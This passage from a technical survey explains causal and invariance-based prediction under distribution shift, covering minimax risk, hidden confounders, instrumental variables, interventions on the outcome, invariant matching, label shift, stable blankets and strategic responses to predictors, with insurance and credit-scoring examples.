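Kühne and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. It requires that, for each environment, the set contains a sequence of others in which the invariant covariates keep their distribution, while the advantage of the best predictor for each new environment shrinks to zero. In the three-variable example, the invariant covariate is X1, and Gaussian shifts with growing variance form such a sequence because the advantage is 1/(2 + t²). Fixed shifts do not, because the best predictor for a fixed shift subtracts v and has risk 0.5 however large v is. The averaging step extends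 the result to fixed shifts. Gaussian shifts are mixtures of fixed shifts, and adding mixtures of environments to a set never changes the worst case of any predictor, so we can add the Gaussian shifts to a set of fixed ones.

The argument relies on v being able to take any value. If X2 can shift only by multiples of 10, however large, a rule can subtract the nearest multiple of 10 from X2 − X1 and add half of the remainder to X1. The rule picks the wrong multiple only if e + n is larger than 5 in magnitude, which happens in about 0.04% of cases, and its risk is about 0.51 for every shift in the set. Every linear predictor with a nonzero weight on X2 has infinite worst-case risk over the same set.

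The rule must also treat each case on its own. If v is the same for all cases in an environment, someone with 100 new cases can average X2 − X1 over them, without knowing any outcomes, and subtract the result. This lowers the risk to about 0.505, whatever the shift. The minimax problem excludes this by defining a predictor as a single function of one case's covariates.

*Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) summarises these results by saying that the causal function is minimax when the shifts are "sufficiently strong", which is a little too simple. The paper tests its method for estimating causal functions on the 50 environments with the strongest shifts. The method's mean squared error ranged from 0.11 to 0.70, against 0.12 to 0.75 for a competing method. With additive noise, the true causal function would have the same risk in all 50 environments, so the test probably reflects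 both how well each method estimated that function and how safe causal functions are.

### Shifts that depend on the noise

The shifts so far were independent of the noise terms. Christiansen and colleagues include this independence in their definition of a shift intervention, and without it the size of a shift is a poor measure of its effect. For example, the shift v = −e has a second moment of only 1, but it changes X2 to X1 + e + n − e = X1 + n, which does not contain e. The shift therefore decouples X2, and by the first condition X1 is minimax over any set that includes this shift.

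The shift v = −n is equally large, but it makes X2 equal to Y. In the table, the noise terms and the independent shifts are Gaussian.

| Shift v | Second moment | X2 becomes | Risk of X1/2 + X2/2 | Lowest possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | Y + n | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| independent | 1 | Y + n + v | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| independent | 100 | Y + n + v | 25.5 | 0.99 |
| −n | 1 | Y | 0.25 | 0 |
| −e | 1 | X1 + n | 1.25 | 1 |

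An independent shift with second moment 100 worsens the predictions of least squares far more than v = −e does, but it leaves a little information about e in X2. In the decomposition, an independent shift increases the squared distance and does not change the cross term, while v = −e removes the cross term.

No shift smaller than v = −e can decouple X2. Decoupling requires e and X2 to be uncorrelated. Since E[e·X2] = 1 + E[e·v], E[e·v] must equal −1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives E[v²] ≥ 1, with equality only if v = −e.

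The set does not have to contain a decoupling intervention. Suppose it consists of the undisturbed distribution and the shift v = −2e, which gives X2 = X1 − e + n. In each environment, using X2 lowers the risk to 0.5, but a high X2 given X1 suggests a high e in the undisturbed environment and a low e in the shifted one. In an equal mixture of the two, the estimates of e cancel exactly, because X2 − X1 has the same distribution in both environments. The best predictor in the mixture is therefore X1, with risk 1, so by the averaging argument no rule has a worst case below 1.

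Whether shifts like −e can occur depends on who controls X2 and what they know. Because e = Y − X1, anyone who controls X2 and sees both X1 and Y can produce this shift by replacing the equation X2 = Y + n with X2 = X1 + n. Suppose Y is the cost of a car repair, X1 the usual cost for that kind of damage, and X2 the invoice. A garage produces the shift by billing around the usual cost, whatever the repair really cost. These invoices have a variance of 2, compared with 3 for honest ones, whereas an unlimited independent shift would produce invoices that no insurer would believe. Kühne and colleagues allow such a replacement when the person who sets X2 can use X1 as an additional input.

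## When a hidden common cause exists

In the three-variable example, X1 is both the parent regression and the causal function. The two are equal as long as the noise in Y's equation is independent of Y's parents. They differ when an unobserved variable, called a hidden common cause or hidden confounder, affects both Y and one of its parents.

### The parent regression and the causal function come apart

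Consider a model with one observed covariate:

- X = H + e1 + v
- Y = X + H + e2

Here H, e1 and e2 are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, H is unobserved, and v is a shift of X. X could be a driver's yearly mileage, Y the cost of the driver's insurance claims, and H how rushed the driver is, all measured as deviations from the average. Rushed drivers cover more miles and drive less carefully.

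The causal function f(X) = X has slope 1, so one more unit of mileage adds one unit of cost if the driver is otherwise the same. Without a shift, X has variance 2 and covariance 3 with Y, so the regression of Y on X has slope 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from H, because a driver with high mileage is probably rushed, and the best linear estimate of H from X is X/2.

A predictor with slope b has error (2 − b)H + (1 − b)(e1 + v) + e2. If v has second moment t², its risk is

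$$(2-b)^2 + (1-b)^2(1+t^2) + 1$$

The table compares the two slopes on undisturbed data, under a random shift of 3 up or down (so v² = 9), and under a lottery that assigns each driver's mileage independently of H, with the usual variance of 2.

| Predictor | Risk, undisturbed | Risk, v² = 9 | Risk, X drawn by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5X (regression) | 1.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |
| X (causal function) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
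| best slope for that environment | 1.5 (slope 1.5) | 1.91 (slope 1.09) | 2 (slope 1) |

The regression slope is better until t² reaches 2. That is a shift of about 1.4, one standard deviation of the undisturbed X.

The proof that Y keeps its distribution given its parents assumed that the noise in Y's equation is independent of those parents. Here, when only X is observed, that noise is H + e2, which correlates with X. If all the noise is Gaussian, the mean of Y given X = x is 1.5x in the undisturbed data, 1.5x − 1.5 after a constant shift of 3, and x under the lottery. So {X} is not an invariant set, although X is the only observed cause of Y and Y's equation has not changed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem still applies to the regression of Y on X, which is minimax over all distributions with the same distribution of Y given X as the undisturbed data. But interventions on X now produce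 distributions outside that set, which they could not do if there were no hidden common cause.

The causal function is worst-case optimal even with a hidden common cause, because the three-term decomposition of the risk allows noise that correlates with the covariates. The predictor X has risk 2 with or without an intervention on X, and both conditions from the previous section still apply to it. It is minimax over any set of interventions on X that contains the lottery, which is a decoupling intervention. It is also minimax among linear predictors if shifts are unlimited. In both cases, every other slope has a higher worst-case risk.

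### Rewriting an effect of Y as a hidden common cause

Let c = b − 1 be the amount by which the slope exceeds its causal value. The risk is then (1 − c)² + c²(1 + t²) + 1, which is the risk in the three-variable example with weight c on X2, plus 1. The risks match in this way because, as the previous section showed, substituting Y's equation into the equation for X2 turns e into a hidden common cause of Y and X2. Christiansen and colleagues make the same substitution when X1 acts on Y, and Y on X2, through nonlinear functions. The substitution leaves the distributions unchanged, so any result about the worst case over shifts of X2 carries over from one model to the other. In the three-variable example, e takes the place of H, X2 − X1 that of X, and Y − X1 that of Y − X. The remaining noise, e2, adds 1 to every predictor's risk.

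The rewriting does not work for every model or every intervention:

- **Changes to Y's equation.** The rewritten framework excludes them.
- **Hidden variables between X and Y.** Suppose that mileage affects Y through fatigue M, which nobody records, so that Y = M + e. If M = X + m, we can absorb m into the noise. If M = X·m, the noise spreads out as mileage grows. An intervention on X then changes the distribution of the hidden part of Y's equation, which the framework does not allow.
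- **Interventions on X1.** Christiansen and colleagues write all covariates as one joint equation. Setting X1 to 5 in the original model also moves X2, through Y, so in the joint form it becomes a change to both covariates at once. The decomposition of the risk still holds, but this change belongs to neither of the two classes of intervention for which they prove that training data can reveal the minimax predictor.

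They add that without outside help, data cannot show whether a covariate is a cause or an effect of Y.

### Why the data alone may not reveal the causal function

Three models fit undisturbed data on mileage and claims equally well if the noise is Gaussian. In each, X = H + e1.

| Equation for Y | Causal slope | Variance of Y | Covariance of X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X + H + e2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
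| Y = 1.5X + u, with u independent of X and of variance 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Y = 2X − H + e2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

A Gaussian distribution depends only on its means, variances and covariances, so no amount of Gaussian data can distinguish models that share them. Christiansen and colleagues use the linear Gaussian model with one covariate as their standard example of a model whose causal function cannot be identified.

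Restrictions on the noise sometimes help, and Christiansen and colleagues list linear models with non-Gaussian noise among the cases that need no outside variable. In this example, non-Gaussian noise would rule out the slope 1.5 but not the slope 2, because H and e1 are both unobserved and swapping them turns the first model into the third, whatever their distributions. Restrictions on the shape of the functions also help, but the main results for nonlinear models assume that the noise is independent of X, which excludes a hidden common cause. For models with a hidden common cause, Christiansen and colleagues mention only first attempts.

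### Instruments and two-stage least squares

The usual remedy is an instrument, a variable that moves X, is independent of the hidden causes, and affects Y only through X. Suppose that a motoring club hands out fuel vouchers by coin toss. Let Z be 1 for drivers who get one and −1 for the others, and let the voucher change mileage by Z, so that X = Z + H + e1. Two-stage least squares then uses only the part of X that the instrument explains:

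1. Regress X on Z. Because H and e1 are independent of Z, the slope is 1 and the fitted value of X is simply Z.
2. Regress Y on that fitted value. Substituting gives Y = Z + 2H + e1 + e2, and everything after Z is independent of Z, so the slope is 1, the causal one.

Drivers with a voucher average 2 more units of mileage and 2 more units of cost than the others, so the ratio of the cost difference to the mileage difference is 1. Ordinary regression on the same data gives 4/3, which is closer to 1 than before because the vouchers add variation in X that is unrelated to H.

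One can reach the same answer by keeping the part of X that the instrument does not explain. Let V = X − Z = H + e1 be the residual from the first stage, and regress Y on both X and V. The result is X + V/2, because the best estimate of H from V is V/2. The coefficient of X is again causal. Gnecco, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Boosted Control Functions*, point out that this control-function approach turns the problem into an ordinary regression, so flexible methods such as regression trees can be used. If Z were also known for each new driver, X + V/2 would have risk 1.5 however strongly the vouchers moved mileage. Usually Z is not known, and the predictor can use only X.

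One of the three main ways an instrument can fail is by affecting the outcome through another route. The voucher might do this if, for instance, only motorway filling stations accept it and drivers switch to safer roads. If this adds δZ to Y, two-stage least squares gives an estimate of 1 + δ, and with one instrument and one covariate it is impossible to detect the error from the data.

The instrument may also be weak. With 200 drivers, the usual large-sample formula gives the estimated slope a standard error of about 0.1. If the vouchers moved mileage by only a tenth as much, the standard error would be about 1, twice the error that ordinary regression makes by ignoring H. The estimated effect of Z on X is occasionally close to zero, which makes the ratio very large. This is why, as Christiansen and colleagues note, the estimator has no finite moments when there are exactly as many instruments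 as covariates. K-class estimators reduce this problem by minimising a weighted combination of the ordinary squared error and the two-stage criterion. *Causality and Generalizability* proposes a K-class estimator called PULSE, which chooses the weights so that the prediction errors just pass a test for being uncorrelated with the instruments. In the paper's simulations, PULSE had a lower mean squared error than competing estimators when instruments were weak.

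The third problem is having too few instruments. A linear causal function of several covariates requires at least as many instruments as covariates, and the instruments must move the covariates in different directions. Gnecco and colleagues consider this often infeasible when there are many covariates. In one of their examples, a single variable Z moves two covariates equally:

- X1 = Z + V1
- X2 = Z + V2
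- Y = X1 + U, where the mean of U given V1 and V2 is V1

The function 2X1 − X2 explains the data as well as the true causal function X1 does, because any weights on X1 and X2 that sum to 1 give the same response to Z. A good predictor is still possible, because the difference X1 − X2 equals V1 − V2, which does not contain Z, so one can safely use it to estimate the noise. Suppose V1 and V2 are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. With the causal function X1, the noise to estimate is V1 and its best estimate is (X1 − X2)/2, while with 2X1 − X2, the noise to estimate is V2 and its best estimate is −(X1 − X2)/2. Adding each estimate to its function gives the same predictor, 1.5X1 − 0.5X2.

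Gnecco and colleagues call this predictor the boosted control function. Its risk is 0.5 lower than the true causal function's for every value of Z, and they prove it minimax for Gaussian noise when the variance of Z is unbounded. In their simulations with ten covariates and at most five directions of shift, the estimated boosted control function also outperformed the true causal function. So one can sometimes learn the minimax predictor even when one cannot learn the causal function, though it is minimax only for shifts that arrive through Z.

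### If hidden causes are the normal case

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, object that hidden common causes are pervasive in practice, so restricting a model to causes reduces its accuracy. They trained five methods on tabular benchmarks, such as predicting hospital readmission and food stamp use, with three nested sets of covariates: those that earlier researchers had conservatively judged to be causes, those that were arguably causes, and all of them. In new environments, XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, classified 69.9% of cases correctly with the conservative set, 76.7% with the arguable set and 77.0% with all covariates. All five methods did better with all covariates than with the conservative set. But three of the five did slightly better still with the arguable set, so the results are mostly evidence against choosing too few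 causal covariates, which turns the omitted causes into hidden variables.

Their evidence that hidden causes produce these shifts is indirect. They estimate that the distributions of the covariates and the outcome, and the relation between them, all differ between environments. A hidden common cause would explain these differences, but so would a change in Y's equation. For seven of the eight datasets, they estimate the change in the relation between the covariates and the outcome at about 2, but the measure they use cannot exceed 1 bit for a yes-or-no outcome, so these estimates cannot be right as they stand.

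Benchmark accuracy does not contradict the theorem, because it is an average over the shifts that happened to occur. A stronger objection is that the causal predictor can have higher risk on undisturbed data. In the mileage example, the causal slope raises that risk from 1.5 to 2. Gnecco and colleagues give a general formula for the increase. When shifts can reach every covariate, it is the mean square of the best estimate of the noise from the covariates, here the mean of (X/2)², or 0.5. Someone who expects shifts of less than one standard deviation of X would accept this extra risk for no benefit, and someone without an instrument may not be able to find the causal slope at all.

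Reddy and colleagues also consider a shift that the theorem does not cover, in which the distribution of the hidden cause changes. Suppose that every driver becomes more rushed and H rises by 3. The risk of the causal predictor X rises from 2 to 11, while that of 1.5X rises only from 1.5 to 3.75, because the extra mileage partly reflects the change in H. If H could shift without limit and nothing else changed, the best slope would be 2, which cancels H and keeps the risk at 2 however far H shifts. Ordinary regression can still fail when H shifts. In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the mean of H differed between environments, and a regression on the pooled data found that Y fell as X rose, although Y rose with X within every environment. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean, corrected the sign of the slope.

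They recommend collecting proxies, which are covariates that carry information about the hidden cause, and adding more of them lowered the error in their synthetic data. In the mileage example, suppose the insurer also records the number of speeding fines, W = H + w, where w is independent noise with variance 1. Fines do not cause claims here, so a purely causal predictor would ignore them. But the predictor X + W/2 has risk 1.5 under every shift of mileage, against 2 for X alone, and if H rises by 3 its risk is 3.75 instead of 11. The gain depends on the equation for W staying the same, and a new speed camera would change that equation.

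## When the outcome's own equation changes

A shift in a hidden cause changes the relation between Y and its observed causes, and a change to the equation for Y can do the same. Every version of the theorem so far excludes such changes, because its proof needs either the parent regression, or the causal function and the noise variance, to stay the same. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, call the absence of interventions on Y the fundamental assumption of this line of work. They note that without it, the causal function can change arbitrarily between environments.

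Let Y again be the cost of a car repair, X1 the usual cost for that kind of damage and X2 the garage's invoice. Each of the following changes the relation between Y and X1:

- **The baseline.** Mechanics' wages rise, and every repair costs 200 more than before.
- **The effect of a cause.** Spare parts become dearer, so a repair costs 1.5 times the usual amount for that damage.
- **The spread.** Repairs of the same damage vary more in cost from case to case.
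- **The definition or measurement.** The insurer starts to count the hire car as part of the repair cost.
- **An unobserved cause.** The insured cars get older, older cars cost more to repair, and nobody records their age.

In the last case, as Zuo and Wang point out, Y still keeps its distribution given all its causes, observed and unobserved.

Unlike the other changes, the changed definition does not affect the invoice. If it adds an independent amount w with mean 0 to the recorded cost, the risk of every predictor rises by E[w²], so the ranking of predictors stays the same. The other changes affect the invoice through the true cost, so X2 carries information about them.

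### The mirror image of the causal result

Add a shift u to Y in the three-variable example, independent of X1, e and n and with second moment d², and leave the equation for X2 alone:

- Y = X1 + e + u
- X2 = Y + n

With weight 1 − b on X1 and b on X2, the error is (1 − b)(e + u) − bn, and the risk is

(1 − b)²(1 + d²) + b².

The causal predictor X1 has b = 0 and risk 1 + d². The best weight on X2 and the lowest risk both equal (1 + d²)/(2 + d²), which is always below 1. At d = 3, X1 has risk 10, while the best predictor has risk 10/11, or about 0.91, and puts almost all its weight on X2.

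As d grows, the weight on X1 goes to zero. Predicting Y with X2 alone gives error −n, and so risk 1, for every u. If u can be any size, every linear predictor with b other than 1 has infinite worst-case risk, so the minimax linear predictor uses only the effect, X2, and ignores the cause, X1. With Gaussian noise, X2 alone is minimax among all rules, not just linear ones. The averaging argument used earlier for shifts of X2 shows that every rule has worst-case risk of at least (1 + d²)/(2 + d²) for every d, and this bound approaches 1 as d grows.

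The minimax weight on X2 is 1, which comes from rearranging the equation for X2 as Y = X2 − n. Regressing Y on X2 in the undisturbed data instead gives (2/3)X2, whose risk, (6 + d²)/9, grows without limit as d increases. If the equation were X2 = cY + n, the minimax predictor would be X2/c, with risk 1/c². For c = 0.1 that risk is 100, and X1 would be better until d reached about 10.

This result does not follow from Rojas-Carulla and colleagues' theorem. If u is random and its variance differs between environments, no set of covariates is invariant, including the empty set and {X2}. The distribution of X2 given Y does stay the same.

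### Shifts on both Y and X2

Now let X2 shift as well, by an independent v with second moment t². The risk becomes

$$(1-b)^2(1+d^2) + b^2(1+t^2)$$

and the best weight on X2 is (1 + d²)/(2 + d² + t²). The table gives the risks for shifts of size 3.

| Predictor | Undisturbed | d = 3, t = 0 | d = 0, t = 3 | d = 3, t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| X1/2 + X2/2 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5 |
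| X2 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| best weights for that environment | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 5 |

When d and t are equal, the best weights are 1/2 and 1/2, which are the least-squares weights from the undisturbed data. Because the risk rises with both d² and t², these weights are also minimax among linear predictors if d² and t² are only upper limits. Ordinary regression can therefore be the most cautious linear choice for someone who thinks the repair costs and invoices could drift equally far.

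If both shifts are unlimited, no linear predictor has bounded risk, because the risk stays bounded under u only if b = 1 and under v only if b = 0. Nonlinear predictors don't help when the noise is Gaussian, because the lowest possible risk under Gaussian shifts is (1 + d²)(1 + t²)/(2 + d² + t²), which grows without limit when d and t both do.

If v is unlimited but u is bounded, the best weight on X2 goes to 0 and the causal predictor is minimax again, with risk 1 + d². So the causal result still holds when the disturbance of Y is bounded. Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, state this for linear models in general, including models in which observed anchor variables act on Y. They require the second moment of the disturbance of Y, and the products of that disturbance with the disturbances of the covariates, to be finite. The result needs a common upper limit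 on these quantities, because otherwise d can be arbitrarily large and every linear predictor has infinite worst-case risk.

### Learning the weights from two environments

The ratio of d² to t² is usually unknown, but two training environments can reveal it if they differ in the same way as future environments will. Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, use only second moments and allow any variable to be disturbed, including Y. Let G_Δ be the difference between the two environments in the matrix E[XXᵀ], and Z_Δ the difference in the vector E[XY]. Their estimator has a setting γ. At γ = 0 it is least squares on the pooled data, and as γ grows it approaches a solution of

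$$G_\Delta\,\beta = Z_\Delta$$

In the three-variable example, let one environment be undisturbed and the other contain both u and v. E[X2²] then differs by d² + t² and E[X2·Y] by d², so the weight on X2 is d²/(d² + t²). The equation leaves the weight on X1 open, and the pooled data set it to the remainder. The formula gives 0 on X2 if only X2 shifts and 1 if only Y shifts, which are the causal result and its mirror image. In a simulation by Berarducci and colleagues with shifts on every observed variable, the causal weights were 1 on the cause and 0 on the effect, but the limiting weights were 0.44 and −0.92. (The effect had a negative coefficient on Y.)

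Their guarantee is weaker than it looks, because it can fail to cover one of the training environments. They prove that the worst-case risk over a set of environments that grows with γ equals the average risk in the two training environments plus a penalty that is zero at the limiting weights. With d = t = 3, those weights are 1/2 and 1/2, and their risks in the two training environments are 0.5 and 5. The theorem puts their worst-case risk at 2.75, however large γ is. This is less than 5, so the set excludes the second training environment. The theorem is correct for the set as defined, but the definition includes only the part of the extra variation in Y that the covariates can explain, here 4.5 out of 9. If only one of Y and X2 shifts, the set leaves nothing out.

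### Invariant matching

A fixed predictor can only hedge against changes in Y's equation. If many new cases arrive together, their covariates can reveal what has changed before any outcomes are observed. Du and Xiang use this idea in invariant matching, a method they introduced in *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response*, also from 2022.

Suppose that the effect of X1 on Y varies between environments, so that Y = aX1 + e, while X2 = Y + n stays as it was. The best prediction of Y from both covariates is aX1/2 + X2/2, which depends on the unknown a. But the regression of X2 on X1 also has slope a, and one can estimate it without outcomes. Therefore

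$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[X_2 \mid X_1] + \tfrac12\,X_2$$

and the two coefficients of 1/2 are the same in every environment. *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable* (2023) explains the name: the coefficients of the two regressions change in matching ways, so a constant multiple of one cancels the change in the other.

The method first learns the two coefficients from training data with outcomes. This takes at least two environments with different values of a, because within a single environment E[X2 | X1] is a multiple of X1 and the two cannot be separated. In the new environment, the method regresses X2 on X1 and applies the learned coefficients. If a changes from 1 to 3, the risk is 5 for X1, 1.5 for X1/2 + X2/2, 1 for X2, and 0.5 for the matched prediction, whose risk is the same for every a. The method also handles a constant shift of Y,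 which appears as a new intercept in the regression of X2 on X1.

Instead of invariance given the parents, the method assumes that Y has at least one child whose own equation does not change and which is not a descendant of a disturbed child. Du and Xiang note that if Y has no child, the new covariates contain no information about the change in Y. In the example, the assumption fails if Y is undisturbed and X2 shifts by 3. The regression of X2 on X1 is then the same as if Y had shifted by 3, so the matched prediction is 3 too high on average. Its risk is 9.5, compared with 1 for the prediction from X1.

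A change in the variance of Y's noise is harder to handle. The random shift u above is a change of this kind if each case has its own draw. The regression of X2 on X1 then stays the same while the best weight on X2 changes, so the matching relation above fails. Du and Xiang show that matching can still recover the regression of Y on its parents, but in the example that regression is X1, which has risk 10 at d = 3. The new covariates contain information about the best weight that matching doesn't use. The variance of X2 − X1 rises from 2 to 11, so if the variance of n is known to be 1, the best weight on X2 is 10/11.

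In their simulations of linear models with nine variables, the coefficients of Y's causes changed by up to 2 in training and up to 10 in the test environments. Matching did best, and neither of two invariance-based competitors improved on least squares. The search for valid relations limits matching in practice. By their formula, 15 covariates give about 143 million candidates, and the selected relations met one of the theorem's conditions only about 75% of the time.

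Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend matching to categorical outcomes. Suppose that past customers with five safety features had average repair bills of 1,000 if they made a claim and 100 if they did not. In a new market, where the insurer has bills but no claims records, the average bill for such customers is 190. If the two group averages still hold there, the claim probability p solves 1,000p + 100(1 − p) = 190, so p is 10%. To set a new customer's premium, the insurer needs only the average bill of earlier customers. An outcome Y with L categories requires L − 1 children with unchanged equations, and their averages must differ enough between the categories for the equations to have a unique solution. The method does not need the parents of Y, so a hidden cause of Y is a problem only if it also affects one of those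 children.

### Label shift

Label shift is an older assumption that the distribution of Y changes but the distribution of all the covariates given Y does not. It suits problems in which Y causes the covariates. *Efficient Inference under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) gives as examples diseases that cause symptoms and objects that cause sensory observations. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but it produces the same symptoms.

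To correct a prediction for label shift, one only needs to reweight the outcomes. In the notation of *TAFFY* (2026), which describes a prediction model for tabular data, the new probability of y given x is proportional to a(y)·p₀(y | x), where p₀ is the old probability and a(y) is the factor by which outcome y has become more common. Suppose a patient's symptoms indicated a 50% chance of disease when 10% of patients had it, and 30% have it now. The weights are 3 for disease and 0.78 for no disease, so the chance rises to 79%. One can estimate the new share of patients with the disease from the new patients' symptoms alone.

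The three-variable example satisfies label shift for X2 but not for X1, because a shift in Y's equation changes how X1 and Y are related. With Gaussian variables and d = 3, the variance of Y rises from 2 to 11. The corrected predictor from X2 alone is (11/12)X2, with risk 0.92, close to the best possible risk of 0.91. Wrongly applying the correction to both covariates gives the predictor 0.63(X1 + X2), with risk 1.84. This risk is far below the causal predictor's 10 but higher than that of using X2 without any correction.

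Two recent papers weaken the assumption. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows a change in the distribution of Y given some of the covariates. It builds on the sparse joint shift assumption, under which the distribution of the remaining covariates given Y and the first group stays the same. The example satisfies this assumption, with X1 as the first group and X2 as the rest, because X2 = Y + n holds however Y's equation changes.

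*When few labeled target data suffice* (2025) considers changes in how strongly Y affects the covariates, and requires only that some combinations of the covariates keep their distribution given Y. For example, suppose X2 = (1 + c)Y + n and X3 = cY + m, where c varies between environments. Then X2 − X3 = Y + n − m, which does not depend on c. This works in a new environment only if the coefficients change there by a combination of changes that already occurred between the training environments. A change in the effect of Y on X2 alone would also change X2 − X3.

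## When only some covariates can be disturbed

An effect of Y is a risky predictor only if an intervention can change how it depends on Y. This is often possible for some effects but not others. For example, a garage can pad its invoice but cannot easily change the figure an independent assessor reaches after inspecting the repaired car.

Suppose again that nothing changes Y's equation, and add the assessor's figure, X3, to the three-variable example:

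- Y = X1 + e
- X2 = Y + n + v
- X3 = Y + n3

The noise n3 is independent of everything else and has mean 0 and variance 1. Interventions may change X1 and X2 but not the equation for X3. The predictor X1/2 + X3/2 has risk 1/2 however far X1 or X2 shifts, because its error, (e − n3)/2, contains neither covariate.

| Predictor | Risk, undisturbed | Risk, X2 shifted by 10 | Risk, X1 shifted by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
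| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X1/2 + X3/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (2/3)X3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 11.78 |
| (X1 + X2 + X3)/3 | 0.33 | 11.44 | 0.33 |

The last row is least squares on all three covariates, which does best until someone shifts X2. The predictor (2/3)X3 shrinks the assessor's figure towards 0, the average of Y in the undisturbed data, and this is a mistake once X1 has risen by 10 and raised Y. Both {X1} and {X1, X3} are invariant sets here, and the larger one gives better predictions.

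### The stable blanket

Within a single environment, the regression of Y on its Markov blanket has the lowest possible risk, because the other covariates add no information about Y once the blanket is known. If there are no hidden variables, the Markov blanket consists of Y's parents, its children and the other parents of those children. In the example, it contains all three covariates. This set is not invariant, because the relation between X2 and Y changes with v.

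Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define a smaller set, the stable blanket. One can find it from the causal graph in three steps:

1. Mark the children of Y whose equations interventions can change. Call these the disturbed children.
2. Remove the disturbed children and all their descendants.
3. From the covariates that remain, take the smallest set that makes the others uninformative about Y.

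The result provably consists of Y's parents, its remaining children, and the other parents of those children. In the example, this set is {X1, X3}.

The predictor must leave out the descendants because they pass the disturbance on. If a clerk copies the invoice into a ledger, the ledger entry also contains v.

Observing the other parents of a child of Y makes the child more useful for predicting Y. Suppose that a clean car looks more expensively repaired, so that X3 = Y + Z + n3, where Z measures how well the garage has cleaned the car and has variance 1. Z alone gives no information about Y, but it lets us subtract the effect of cleaning from X3. The predictor X1/2 + (X3 − Z)/2 has risk 0.5 however much the garage cleans. Without Z, the best weights on the undisturbed data are 2/3 on X1 and 1/3 on X3, with risk 0.67, and the risk rises to 11.78 if the garage raises Z by 10.

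The size of the stable blanket depends on which covariates the interventions act on. If they act on none, it equals the Markov blanket, and if they act on all of them, it shrinks to the parents.

Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest risk, averaged over the environments, among all sets given which the conditional mean of Y never changes. An average can hide a bad environment, and Kühne and colleagues prove a stronger result. In every single environment, the regression on the stable blanket has the lowest risk among all predictors that do not use the disturbed children or their descendants. The proof has four steps:

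1. Call the covariates that remain after the removal the permitted covariates. Given all of them, Y has the same distribution in every environment, because an intervention can then affect the relation only through a disturbed child, and nobody is looking at those children or their descendants.
2. Given the stable blanket, the other permitted covariates carry no further information about Y.
3. The regression on the stable blanket is therefore the conditional mean of Y given all the permitted covariates, in every environment.
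4. No function of the permitted covariates has a lower risk than that conditional mean.

The parents are among the permitted covariates, so the regression on the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parent regression in every environment, however strong the interventions are.

For linear models, Pfister and colleagues prove that the weights ordinary least squares gives to covariates outside the stable blanket go to zero as the variance of the shifts across the training environments grows. In the example, if shifts of X2 have second moment t², the weight on X2 in the pooled data is 1/(3 + 2t²), or about 0.005 at t = 10. Even that weight would raise the risk from about 0.5 to about 25 if X2 later shifted by 1,000.

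### When people react to the predictor

Kühne and colleagues study a game in which an insurer (the leader) commits to a prediction rule, and a customer (the follower) then chooses the intervention that suits them best. Different rules may lead the customer to choose different interventions, so a rule with lower risk than another in every environment is not necessarily the better choice.

They prove that the stable blanket still does at least as well as the parents for two kinds of follower:

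- **A saboteur**, who wants the leader's error to be as large as possible. If one rule has a lower risk in every environment, its largest risk is lower too.
- **Someone who wants a high or a low prediction**, and who may pay a cost for changing the covariates, as long as the cost does not depend on the rule. For the regression on any invariant set, the average prediction in an environment equals the average outcome there. The two rules therefore have the same average prediction in every environment, and the follower's best choices are the same under both.

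With either rule, customers as a group can lower their average predicted claims only by lowering their average actual claims.

Credit scoring shows why this matters. US credit scores have traditionally counted accounts on which an applicant is only an "authorised user", who may use the card but is not liable for the debt. For a fee, credit-repair companies add applicants to a stranger's well-kept account. Kühne and colleagues cite an estimate by Brevoort, Avery and Canner that one such account moves 28% of subprime borrowers and 35% of near-prime borrowers into a higher credit-quality segment, although their repayment behaviour stays the same. In 2007 FICO, which develops the scores, announced that its next model would ignore these accounts. After warnings that this might violate a lending regulation, it reduced the accounts' weight instead. Ignoring them would have had no statistically detectable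 effect on overall accuracy, but would have made predictions significantly worse for applicants with two or fewer accounts of their own.

For other followers, the order can reverse. Kühne and colleagues construct a case where the follower controls a switch. Y is 1 with probability 1/2 when the switch is off and 1/3 when it is on. A second covariate equals Y when the switch is on and 0 when it is off. The switch is Y's only parent, and the stable blanket contains both covariates.

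| Predictor | Risk, switch off | Risk, switch on | Follower's choice | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent regression | 0.25 | 0.22 | on | 0.22 |
| Stable-blanket regression | 0.25 | 0 | off | 0.25 |

This follower chooses the switch setting that makes the mean square of the predictions smaller. Under the parent regression, that mean square is 1/4 with the switch off and 1/9 with it on, so the follower turns it on. Under the stable-blanket regression, it is 1/4 with the switch off and 1/3 with it on, so the follower leaves it off. The stable-blanket regression predicts at least as well as the parent regression in each environment, but a leader who uses it ends up in the environment where prediction is harder.

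The worst case can also mislead when the follower is not hostile. An earlier section described two covariates, U = Y + noise + v and W = noise + v, for which (U − W)/3 has risk 2/3 as long as v acts on both. Suppose that v is always −1, and that the follower can replace U with fresh noise but wants a low average prediction. Replacing U would raise the average prediction from 0 to 1/3, so the follower leaves it alone. The risk of (U − W)/3 is then 2/3, while the stable blanket, which is empty here and predicts 0, has risk 1. But the worst-case risk of (U − W)/3 over both environments is 4/3, so comparing worst cases would favor the stable blanket.

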